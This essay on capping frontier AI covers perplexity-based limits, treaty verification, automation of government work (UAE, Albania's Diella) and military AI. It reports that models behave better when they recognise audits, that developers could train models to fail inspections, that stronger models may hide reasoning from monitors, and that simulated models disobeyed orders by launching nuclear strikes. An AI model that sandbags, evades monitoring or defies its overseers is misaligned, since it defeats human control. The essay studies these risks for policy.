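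perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the next four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model did as well as if it had chosen each word from four equally likely candidates. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

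Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. In the example, it is 2 bits per word for the first model and 1 bit for the second. For scale, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that specifying a token from GPT-4's vocabulary would take about 16 bits for someone who knew nothing about how common different tokens are, and about 11 for someone who knew only their frequencies. Those correspond to perplexities of roughly 65,000 and 2,000.

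Perplexity has advantages as the basis for a limit. It sums up broad ability in one number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as exam scores do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. Tenobrus, who works at the independent evaluator METR but was speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better guide than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

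On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

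Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop. But as long as each company judges its own safeguards, it has a strong incentive to find them adequate.

Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each and has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the word no better. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, but the developers also have to test their models on the same text. Anthropic's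 best released model has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's data and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code, so we can't tell from these figures which company is ahead.

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) doesn't mind this at first, because he thinks changes within one company's models matter most. That seems right for a company pacing itself, but it would not work for two governments that distrust each other.

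### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued against basing a limit on loss. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect anything a model learns from that stage. Kaplan's evidence includes OpenAI's models, compared using Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

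| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had the same loss, while their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 130 to 140.5. Conversely, METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in ECI scores.

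A few days before Kaplan's reply, Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. The estimate used 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models as a group. On these numbers, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because developers would put more effort into improvements that the cap did not restrict. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. Still, halving the speed would give safety researchers twice as long, and Kaplan's objection does not show that this would be worthless.

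The second problem is that a developer could cheat, or do something close to it, by changing how training ends or adding another training objective. This could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model that emerges from reinforcement learning. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, yet it may be arbitrarily capable. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by raising it. By contrast, to lower its score on an index like the ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

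Kaplan also fears that a cap on pre-training would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can teach a model bad behavior. In the company's automated audits of four recent models, the misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan admits this is weak evidence. The largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the audit.

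OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pre-training lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder for people to monitor. Kaplan concedes that both companies have seen signs of this but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve as well. The two companies disagree about which kind of training is riskier, and neither has enough evidence to settle the question.

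Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, largely agrees with Kaplan, but also wants to know how much of the work of building new models AI is doing and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. So far the discussion has mostly been between two American companies. Some commentators have urged Google to publish its figures as well. No government seems to have taken a position on perplexity yet.

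### What a rival state could verify

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to build models above a certain test score. A Chinese inspector at an American data center could count the chips without learning anything about the models running on them, and recount them a month later. To check a score, the inspector would need extensive access to the model and some proof that it was the one the company used. Since a model is a file, the company could keep a better version elsewhere. It could also resume training the day after the inspector left.

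Under a treaty that limits what models can do, developers would also want low test scores. They normally want high ones, so testers have learned to watch for inflated scores. A model that exceeded the limit during an inspection would be convincing evidence of a violation, but a model that stayed below it would be much weaker evidence of compliance, since its owner could have trained it to fail. Kaplan's point that companies won't weaken their own products doesn't apply to a military model that has no customers. An army could show inspectors a weakened version and keep the original.

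Released products are a poor guide to a company's strongest models. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3, against 179.4 for the best model it had released. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees, and test such models before release. This could work well within one country, but it is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government allowing the other's officials the same access.

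Perplexity would be easier to check than most abilities, because the result doesn't depend on skillful prompting. Inspectors could bring text written that week, which no model had seen in training, and run the model on it. But they would have to test the version of the model from before reinforcement learning. Its owner no longer needs that version and could substitute a worse one. As with compute accounting, inspectors would also need a computer that both sides trusted.

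A chip count gives an upper limit on how much training could have happened at the sites inspectors know about, whereas a capability test covers only the models the owner presents. But a chip count can miss hidden sites, and better algorithms let the same number of chips do more. Governments could use chip counts and capability tests together without relying on each other's honesty about secret models. They could jointly train reference models at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP with the best published methods, test them each year, and lower the compute cap when the scores rise. This would keep the cap up to date with public research, but not with methods that one government kept secret.

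## Limits on handing government work to AI

A government can hand over much of its work to AI models that no compute cap or capability limit would forbid. An integration agreement for the civil service would therefore have to regulate how government offices use AI, starting with which decisions people must still make.

### Why governments need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) describes three ways in which a state depends on the people it governs, all of which AI could weaken. The state needs people to pay taxes, to carry out its orders, and to write, interpret and apply its laws.

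In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue, so a government that lets its schools and hospitals decay will eventually have less to spend. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from the profits of the companies that own them, and a government could neglect its citizens or ignore their votes without losing much revenue.

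People who carry out orders can also refuse. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official obeyed, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year. An AI system would have sent the dismissal letter unless someone had trained it to refuse, and whoever controls the training can remove that refusal.

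Kulveit and colleagues apply this mainly to the security forces. A government can't antagonize its police, or the part of the population they come from, too much, because the police might stand aside during an uprising. Automated surveillance and policing would remove that risk, and might also stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

Officials aren't always right to refuse. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry, whereas software would have issued them. Automation removes a check that sometimes protects citizens and sometimes gets in their way.

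The effect on law is the hardest to judge. Citizens can use the law against their government only if they, or lawyers they can afford, understand it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make legislation much more complex, and that people would then need even more AI to review it. Politicians might still vote on every bill but rely on AI to tell them what the bill should contain and what the current law is. But most people already can't follow tax law, and a free AI adviser that explained it would give them better legal help than they have now. The effect depends largely on whether the government controls the adviser.

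### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already fund themselves largely without taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence for the tax argument. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and still is one. A country with strong courts and parties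 might keep them after its tax base changes, at least for a while.

In another respect, the comparison with oil states understates the danger. Their rulers still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, so they have to keep many people content, but AI could replace those people as well.

AI revenue also differs from oil revenue because AI companies can move their profits abroad, while an oil field stays in place and a government can seize it. A few AI companies might provide both a large share of a state's revenue and the systems that run its ministries. The government would then depend less on its citizens and more on those companies, so influence might pass to the companies' owners rather than to the rulers.

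Citizens of the Gulf oil states often live well, with free health care and generous housing support. That fits what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people are comfortable but have little say.

### What an agreement could restrict

No published draft of an integration agreement seems to have anything like the detail of the compute treaty by Scher and colleagues. The simplest design would be a list of decisions that only people may make. For four important kinds of decision, it might look like this:

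| Decision | Possible rule | What AI could still do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | A named official orders it and a judge reviews it | Search records and flag suspects | Officials may simply follow the flag |
| Sentencing | A judge sets and explains each sentence | Find precedents and calculate the legal range | A risk score may settle the outcome |
| Benefits | A person makes every refusal or cut | Grant clear claims | Reviewers may have too little time |
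| Lawmaking | Elected members choose the aims and approve the text | Translate, compare and draft | Drafts may arrive faster than members can read them |

Germany already has a general rule of this kind. Its Administrative Procedure Act allows fully automated decisions only where another law permits them and the official would have had no discretion or room for judgment. A law could therefore let a machine calculate a fee, but an official would have to decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

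Reserving difficult cases for human officials protects the people involved in them. It does less to preserve citizens' leverage over the state, because most government work is routine. A ministry could leave every difficult case to a person and still automate nine-tenths of its files, replacing most of its staff.

An agreement could instead protect a share of government posts. Employees are easy to count, but a common quota would make no sense because government employs about 30 percent of workers in Norway and about 5 percent in Japan. Each country could promise to keep, say, 70 percent of the posts it had in a base year. However, it could cheat by paying people while AI did all their work. A better test might be to switch the AI off for a week each year and see whether the staff still understood the work well enough to run the office, though this would be expensive and unpopular.

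Any such agreement also needs to define a human decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, although national law can authorize exceptions. An organization might try to avoid the restriction by having a clerk click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

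The ruling's test is what determined the outcome, which is a much better test than who signed the letter. An integration agreement might count a decision as human only if the official saw the underlying evidence, had time to consider it, and could reverse the AI's proposal without penalty.

### Seventy-two seconds for each decision

Rules that require a person to approve what an AI system proposes go by the name *human in the loop*. Suppose an official approves 400 AI decisions on disability benefits in an eight-hour day, with no breaks:

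(8 × 3,600 seconds) / 400 decisions = 72 seconds per decision

The official can read a short summary in 72 seconds, presumably one written by the AI, but not a medical report. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, one person can review 32 claims a day, so 400 claims a day would need 12 or 13 people.

The 4,000 officials in the imaginary pension ministry described earlier could decide 128,000 claims a day at that careful pace. If each official decided 400 claims a day, 320 officials would be enough. The ministry could then dismiss 92 percent of its staff and truthfully report that a person had approved every decision.

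Officials who review an algorithm's results have often changed very few of them. From 2014, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. They had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to victims of domestic violence. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept its automatic risk score about 95 percent of the time.

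Other studies found that officials were more independent of algorithmic scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, during a period when a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk scores. The workers, who had other information about the families and could override the recommendation, were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider a risk score changed their bail decisions at first, but that they gradually returned to their old habits.

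So people don't always defer to machines. But judges have high status, job security and views of their own, and the Allegheny workers had independent evidence. The official with 72 seconds has neither the time nor the information to challenge the machine. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Green also argues that these policies can make a bad system look acceptable and shift the blame to the reviewer.

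A low rate of changes doesn't prove that the reviewer is useless. If the benefits system makes 400 decisions a day and is wrong in 5 percent of them, it makes 20 mistakes a day. An official who changed results at the Polish rate would change about 2.3 decisions a day, and so catch at most 12 percent of the mistakes. But if the system is wrong in only 0.5 percent of cases, it makes two mistakes a day, and the same official could be catching both.

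Supervisors could test whether officials catch errors by adding files with known ones. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to check that staff are watching. If an official missed 80 of 100 planted errors, that official's approvals would provide very little human control, even if the rules required it. An agreement could set a minimum score on this test or a maximum number of files per person. Either would reduce the savings the government hoped to get from using AI.

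### Existing rules and their gaps

The closest thing to an international agreement on this subject is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed it, but China has not.

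Signing the convention does not bind a country to its rules. The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including three Council members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, because it isn't a Council member. After Albania signed, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed the EU's ratification but still gave no date of entry into force for it. The convention therefore had no parties in the strict sense in mid-2026.

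Once in force, the convention will require governments to assess the risks of AI, oversee its use and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. Governments must also consider whether to ban certain uses. But the convention does not reserve any decisions for people or limit how much work a government may automate. A state could hand nearly all its routine administration to AI and still comply, as long as it respected human rights and gave people a working way to appeal.

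The convention also lets states exempt activities that protect national security, although these must still comply with international human rights law, and it excludes national defense altogether. Shortly before the negotiations ended, *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (Hickok and Shattuck, 2024) described pressure to exempt security agencies and private companies. It quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that governments could use a security exemption as an excuse for mass surveillance at home. The security exemption is a serious gap for anyone worried about disempowerment, because officials' ability to refuse may matter most in intelligence services.

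The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public bodies use it to decide who may receive essential benefits, and in many uses in policing, asylum and the courts. Public bodies that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, who must be able to reject or reverse the system's output. The Act also requires providers to make these people aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

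The Act doesn't say how many cases one person may review. The official with 72 seconds might formally comply if the training was adequate and the reject button worked. Systems that only do preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk category, and the Act excludes AI used exclusively for national security. An introductory clause states that the final decision in court must remain a human activity, but such clauses guide interpretation and don't create duties on their own.

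Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers the public uses on the Act's list, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. At least one government outside the EU intends to automate a large part of its work by April 2028, about four months after the EU's rules for public uses start to apply.

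### The United Arab Emirates and Albania

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to *agentic AI*, which carries out a series of actions without a person directing each step. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the system, which gives them a personal reason to automate even where a careful official might wait.

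It is unclear how much people will still decide. In May, Dubai Protocol's progress report *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) again described systems that make decisions independently. By August the program had reached strategy and policymaking, and the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quoted the official Huda Al Hashimi's motto, "Human leads, AI enables." In November the Cabinet approved a detailed strategy. Its main targets, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), include training 80,000 federal employees in AI and cutting the time that government operations take by at least half. It is not clear from the announcements whether "50 percent" refers to procedures, decisions or hours of work. A treaty that limited delegation to a certain share would have to define that share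 in terms of one of these.

The UAE is also using AI to make law. In April 2025 it set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. The AI system will suggest changes to laws and speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, under a government white paper, AI would draft legislation for review within limits that people set. If a ten-month process is cut to three months, reviewers will have to read faster or read less unless the government hires more of them.

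The UAE's experience won't show much about whether automation weakens democracy, because oil has long paid for much of its government and citizens elect only half the members of an advisory national council. If the program works, though, other governments will want to copy it, including some whose citizens have more influence to lose.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a cabinet minister. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which Rama promised would be completely free of corruption. Rama later described a more limited role in a speech published by the Albanian Government. He said a very high percentage of the procurement work would no longer involve people, but the responsible commission would still make the final decision using the information Diella provided.

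Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the presidential decrees that mentioned the virtual minister, Diella. The court refused in October 2026. It stressed that using AI can't create, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The full reasoning appeared in November, and Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes from it. Legally, Diella is a tool for processing procurement data and doesn't hold an office. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

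The court's answer makes legal sense, but it shows how little a rule about formal powers would achieve. Albania has formally delegated nothing, because the commission decides, but the commission may depend entirely on what Diella collects and how it ranks the bids. To learn whether the members use their own judgment, someone would have to count how often they depart from Diella's advice and check what they read before they vote. Albania's signature on the Council of Europe convention doesn't commit it to publishing such figures.

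The legislature may soon rely on AI too. The government expected 83 AI assistants for members of parliament to be working by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*. They would record sessions, brief members on debates they missed and suggest responses. Each service is modest, but members who used all of them would get much of their knowledge of parliament from one system the government had introduced.

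### The case against limits

Slow government hurts people. Someone who waits five months for a disability payment may lose their home, and having a human handle the claim doesn't make up for that. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a highly automated state might have better services, less crime and less low-level corruption. A treaty that forced governments to keep slow procedures would cause this harm and give up those benefits now to prevent a danger that may never arise.

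A ministry could keep both human control and some of the speed. If AI could grant benefits but only a person could refuse them, the system might approve 320 of a day's 400 claims at once, leaving the official six minutes for each of the other 80. Six minutes is short, but it is five times as long as before, and people with clear claims would get their money immediately. The ministry would still need far fewer officials, so this rule would protect claimants better than it would protect citizens' leverage over the state.

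The case for using AI to reduce corruption is strongest in countries where bribery is common. Rama points out that Albania runs thousands of procurements a year, which depend on thousands of people all being honest and competent, and that many failures come from a lack of expertise. Clerks who no longer handle the bids can't sell the result, but someone can still bribe the people who configure the system or write the tender. Rama promises that outsiders will be able to trace every step Diella takes, but a critic quoted by DW complained that the public doesn't know what data Diella uses or who maintains it. Rama also cites a favorable European assessment of Albanian procurement, which he credits to years of work by the procurement agency. The assessment is therefore better evidence that ordinary reforms can succeed than that AI reduces corruption.

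Poorer countries have a further objection. Rama calls AI a gift for states that have fallen behind, since it could let them skip decades of institution-building. Rich countries with capable civil services could accept a limit on automation fairly easily, but it might leave a country that never had enough trained officials with a bad administration.

Governments will also insist on their right to organize their own offices, though they have already accepted outside rules for some decisions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, requires them to bring anyone arrested on a criminal charge promptly before a judge or similar officer, and to give defendants a hearing before an independent court. Requiring the judge to be human would add little to these obligations. No comparable treaty sets the number of pension clerks a state must employ, and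 few governments would welcome foreign officials asking about it, even if inspectors could verify the answer. Detention and sentencing are therefore the most promising places to begin. But a state could keep all its human judges and still automate most of the work it now needs its citizens to do.

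## Mutual restraint in automating armed forces

Armed forces face much stronger pressure to automate than ministries do, because slow decisions can get their own soldiers killed. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 meters a second comes over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometers away, which gives the crew 83 seconds to recognize it and shoot it down. Warships have carried guns that can do this by themselves since about 1980. Similarly, if jamming cuts a drone pilot's radio link in the last kilometer, the attack fails unless software on the drone can finish it.

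Speed matters in headquarters too. A mobile rocket launcher can fire and drive off within minutes, so a staff that takes an hour to find it, check it and assign a weapon will strike after it has left. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to this situation. Commanders who compare people with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems will keep concluding that the AI should do the job, and a government that holds back may look irresponsible. Each side replaces people with AI partly because the other may be doing the same.

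Wars between smaller countries may add to the pressure to automate armed forces. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that such wars give armed forces a place to test AI and a reason to deploy it before it is safe. They call the argument about hasty deployment plausible but highly conditional, since it depends on how much speed and capability an army gives up for safety. But armies also want weapons that behave predictably and won't attack the wrong side.

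### Weapons, targeting and nuclear command

An integration agreement for armed forces could cover three different activities. One is the use of *autonomous weapons*, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. A limit on such weapons would protect this final human approval before firing.

AI for *targeting and planning* is used at an earlier stage. It searches satellite images and other intelligence for possible targets, ranks them, and suggests which aircraft or missile should hit each one. An officer then approves or rejects each suggestion. Because a human formally makes the decision, a useful limit would have to cover how much time and evidence the officer has, as with the official who has 72 seconds for each benefit claim.

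*Nuclear command* includes the early-warning systems, the advice that leaders receive and the transmission of their orders. A government can leave the launch decision to its president and still automate the systems that supply nearly all the information behind it. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and the president might have 10 minutes to decide. Under its Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) strategy, the US military uses AI to sort and analyze incoming information for commanders. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the strategy's five lines of work is to connect JADC2 with nuclear command.

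### Does a state gain when its rival keeps people in command?

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best arms control might be for each state to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their armed forces. A state could do this without trusting the other side's officers, as long as it believed they were less dangerous than AI systems that pursue military goals without compassion.

Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov ignored the procedure and treated the report as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Americans were safer that night because the Soviet Union had a person in the job. But people also misread accurate data from machines. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew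 believed the plane was descending toward them, while the ship's system showed it climbing.

Fujimoto and Benz also rely on experiments with language models. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play national leaders in a simulated world. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not prevent this. All these models are now out of date, and a simulation is a poor guide to how a model would act in a real crisis. Still, governments have no accepted test that could reassure them that a rival's AI would behave better.

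The argument is less surprising than Fujimoto and Benz suggest, because a state also gains from slow enemy commanders once a war has started, since they are easier to beat. An agreement is difficult because the rival will demand the same restraint in return.

Whether a side gains by automating its armed forces depends on whether the military edge outweighs the added risk of accidental war. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that automation gives one side an edge worth 3 points, at the other's expense, and adds a risk that takes 1 point from both sides. A side that automates alone gains 2 points and its rival loses 4. If both automate, their advantages cancel but the risks add up, so each loses 2. Both would be better off if neither automated, but each does better by automating, regardless of what the other does. If the added risk instead takes 5 points from both sides, a side that automates alone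 loses 2 points, so it has no reason to do it even without an agreement.

Nuclear launch decisions are probably closer to the second case. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it gains little from letting software launch within seconds, and a mistake could kill millions. Drones are closer to the first case because software that keeps them working when jammed wins battles now, while one drone hitting the wrong target rarely starts a war. Countries therefore give up the least by limiting automation in nuclear command and the most by limiting it on the battlefield.

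A state can also be less safe if its automated forces act much faster than a rival's human commanders. A rival government that knows it can't react in time may decide to shoot first, or give junior officers permission to fire. Even the side that is ahead therefore has a reason to want roughly equal limits.

These numbers leave out another benefit of restraint, which is that soldiers, like officials, can refuse an order. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed the next day. A state's citizens and neighbors may be safer while its army can refuse orders, although its rulers may see that ability as a reason to automate.

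### What governments have agreed

Several international texts mention human control of military AI, but none of them binds anyone to keep people in charge.

| Text | Who accepted it | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | United States and China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, without China or Russia | Responsible military use of AI in general | None |
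| Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024 | About 60 states, without China | Human control of nuclear decisions and of the information behind them | None |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | 35 of 85 states present, without the United States or China | Responsible military use of AI in general | None |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention, by consensus | Two more years of work on an "instrument" | Undecided |

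When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement has no definitions, verification or rule about early warning. Biden left office two months later, and the statement does not bind a successor. Still, it matters that two rivals agreed on anything in this area. If automating a launch decision gives as little advantage as it seems to, neither country has much reason to break the promise.

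The Seoul text goes further, calling for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would include much of the analysis that reaches a president. It came from the second of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the Seoul text but China did not, and neither signed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026.

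The American political declaration is mostly about good management. It asks states to have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train personnel against automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included a paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other states endorsed the final text in November 2023. A state could follow the final text and still automate most of its targeting.

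The UN talks could still produce binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 its members asked an expert group to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Forty-two countries said in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

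The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups, complained that the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to weaken the text (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

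This majority didn't help much at the convention's own conference in November, where any country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night in Geneva, the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the talks produced no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

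States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. Such treaties can make a weapon disreputable, but they are weak where a member borders a rival that never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous drones would face the same problem if Russia refused to join.

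### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 shows how a military can keep humans making the decisions and still rely too much on AI. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

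Officers could have checked the targets even at this pace, because they work in parallel. If one officer spent half an hour reviewing each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. Planners also presumably chose many of the targets before the war started. But careful review at this pace needs a large staff, and a commander who expects AI to save labor may not provide one.

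On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. Iran's military had once used the site. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

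How far AI contributed is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told reporters that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). These accounts can all be true, since officers may have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir never considered its responsibility.

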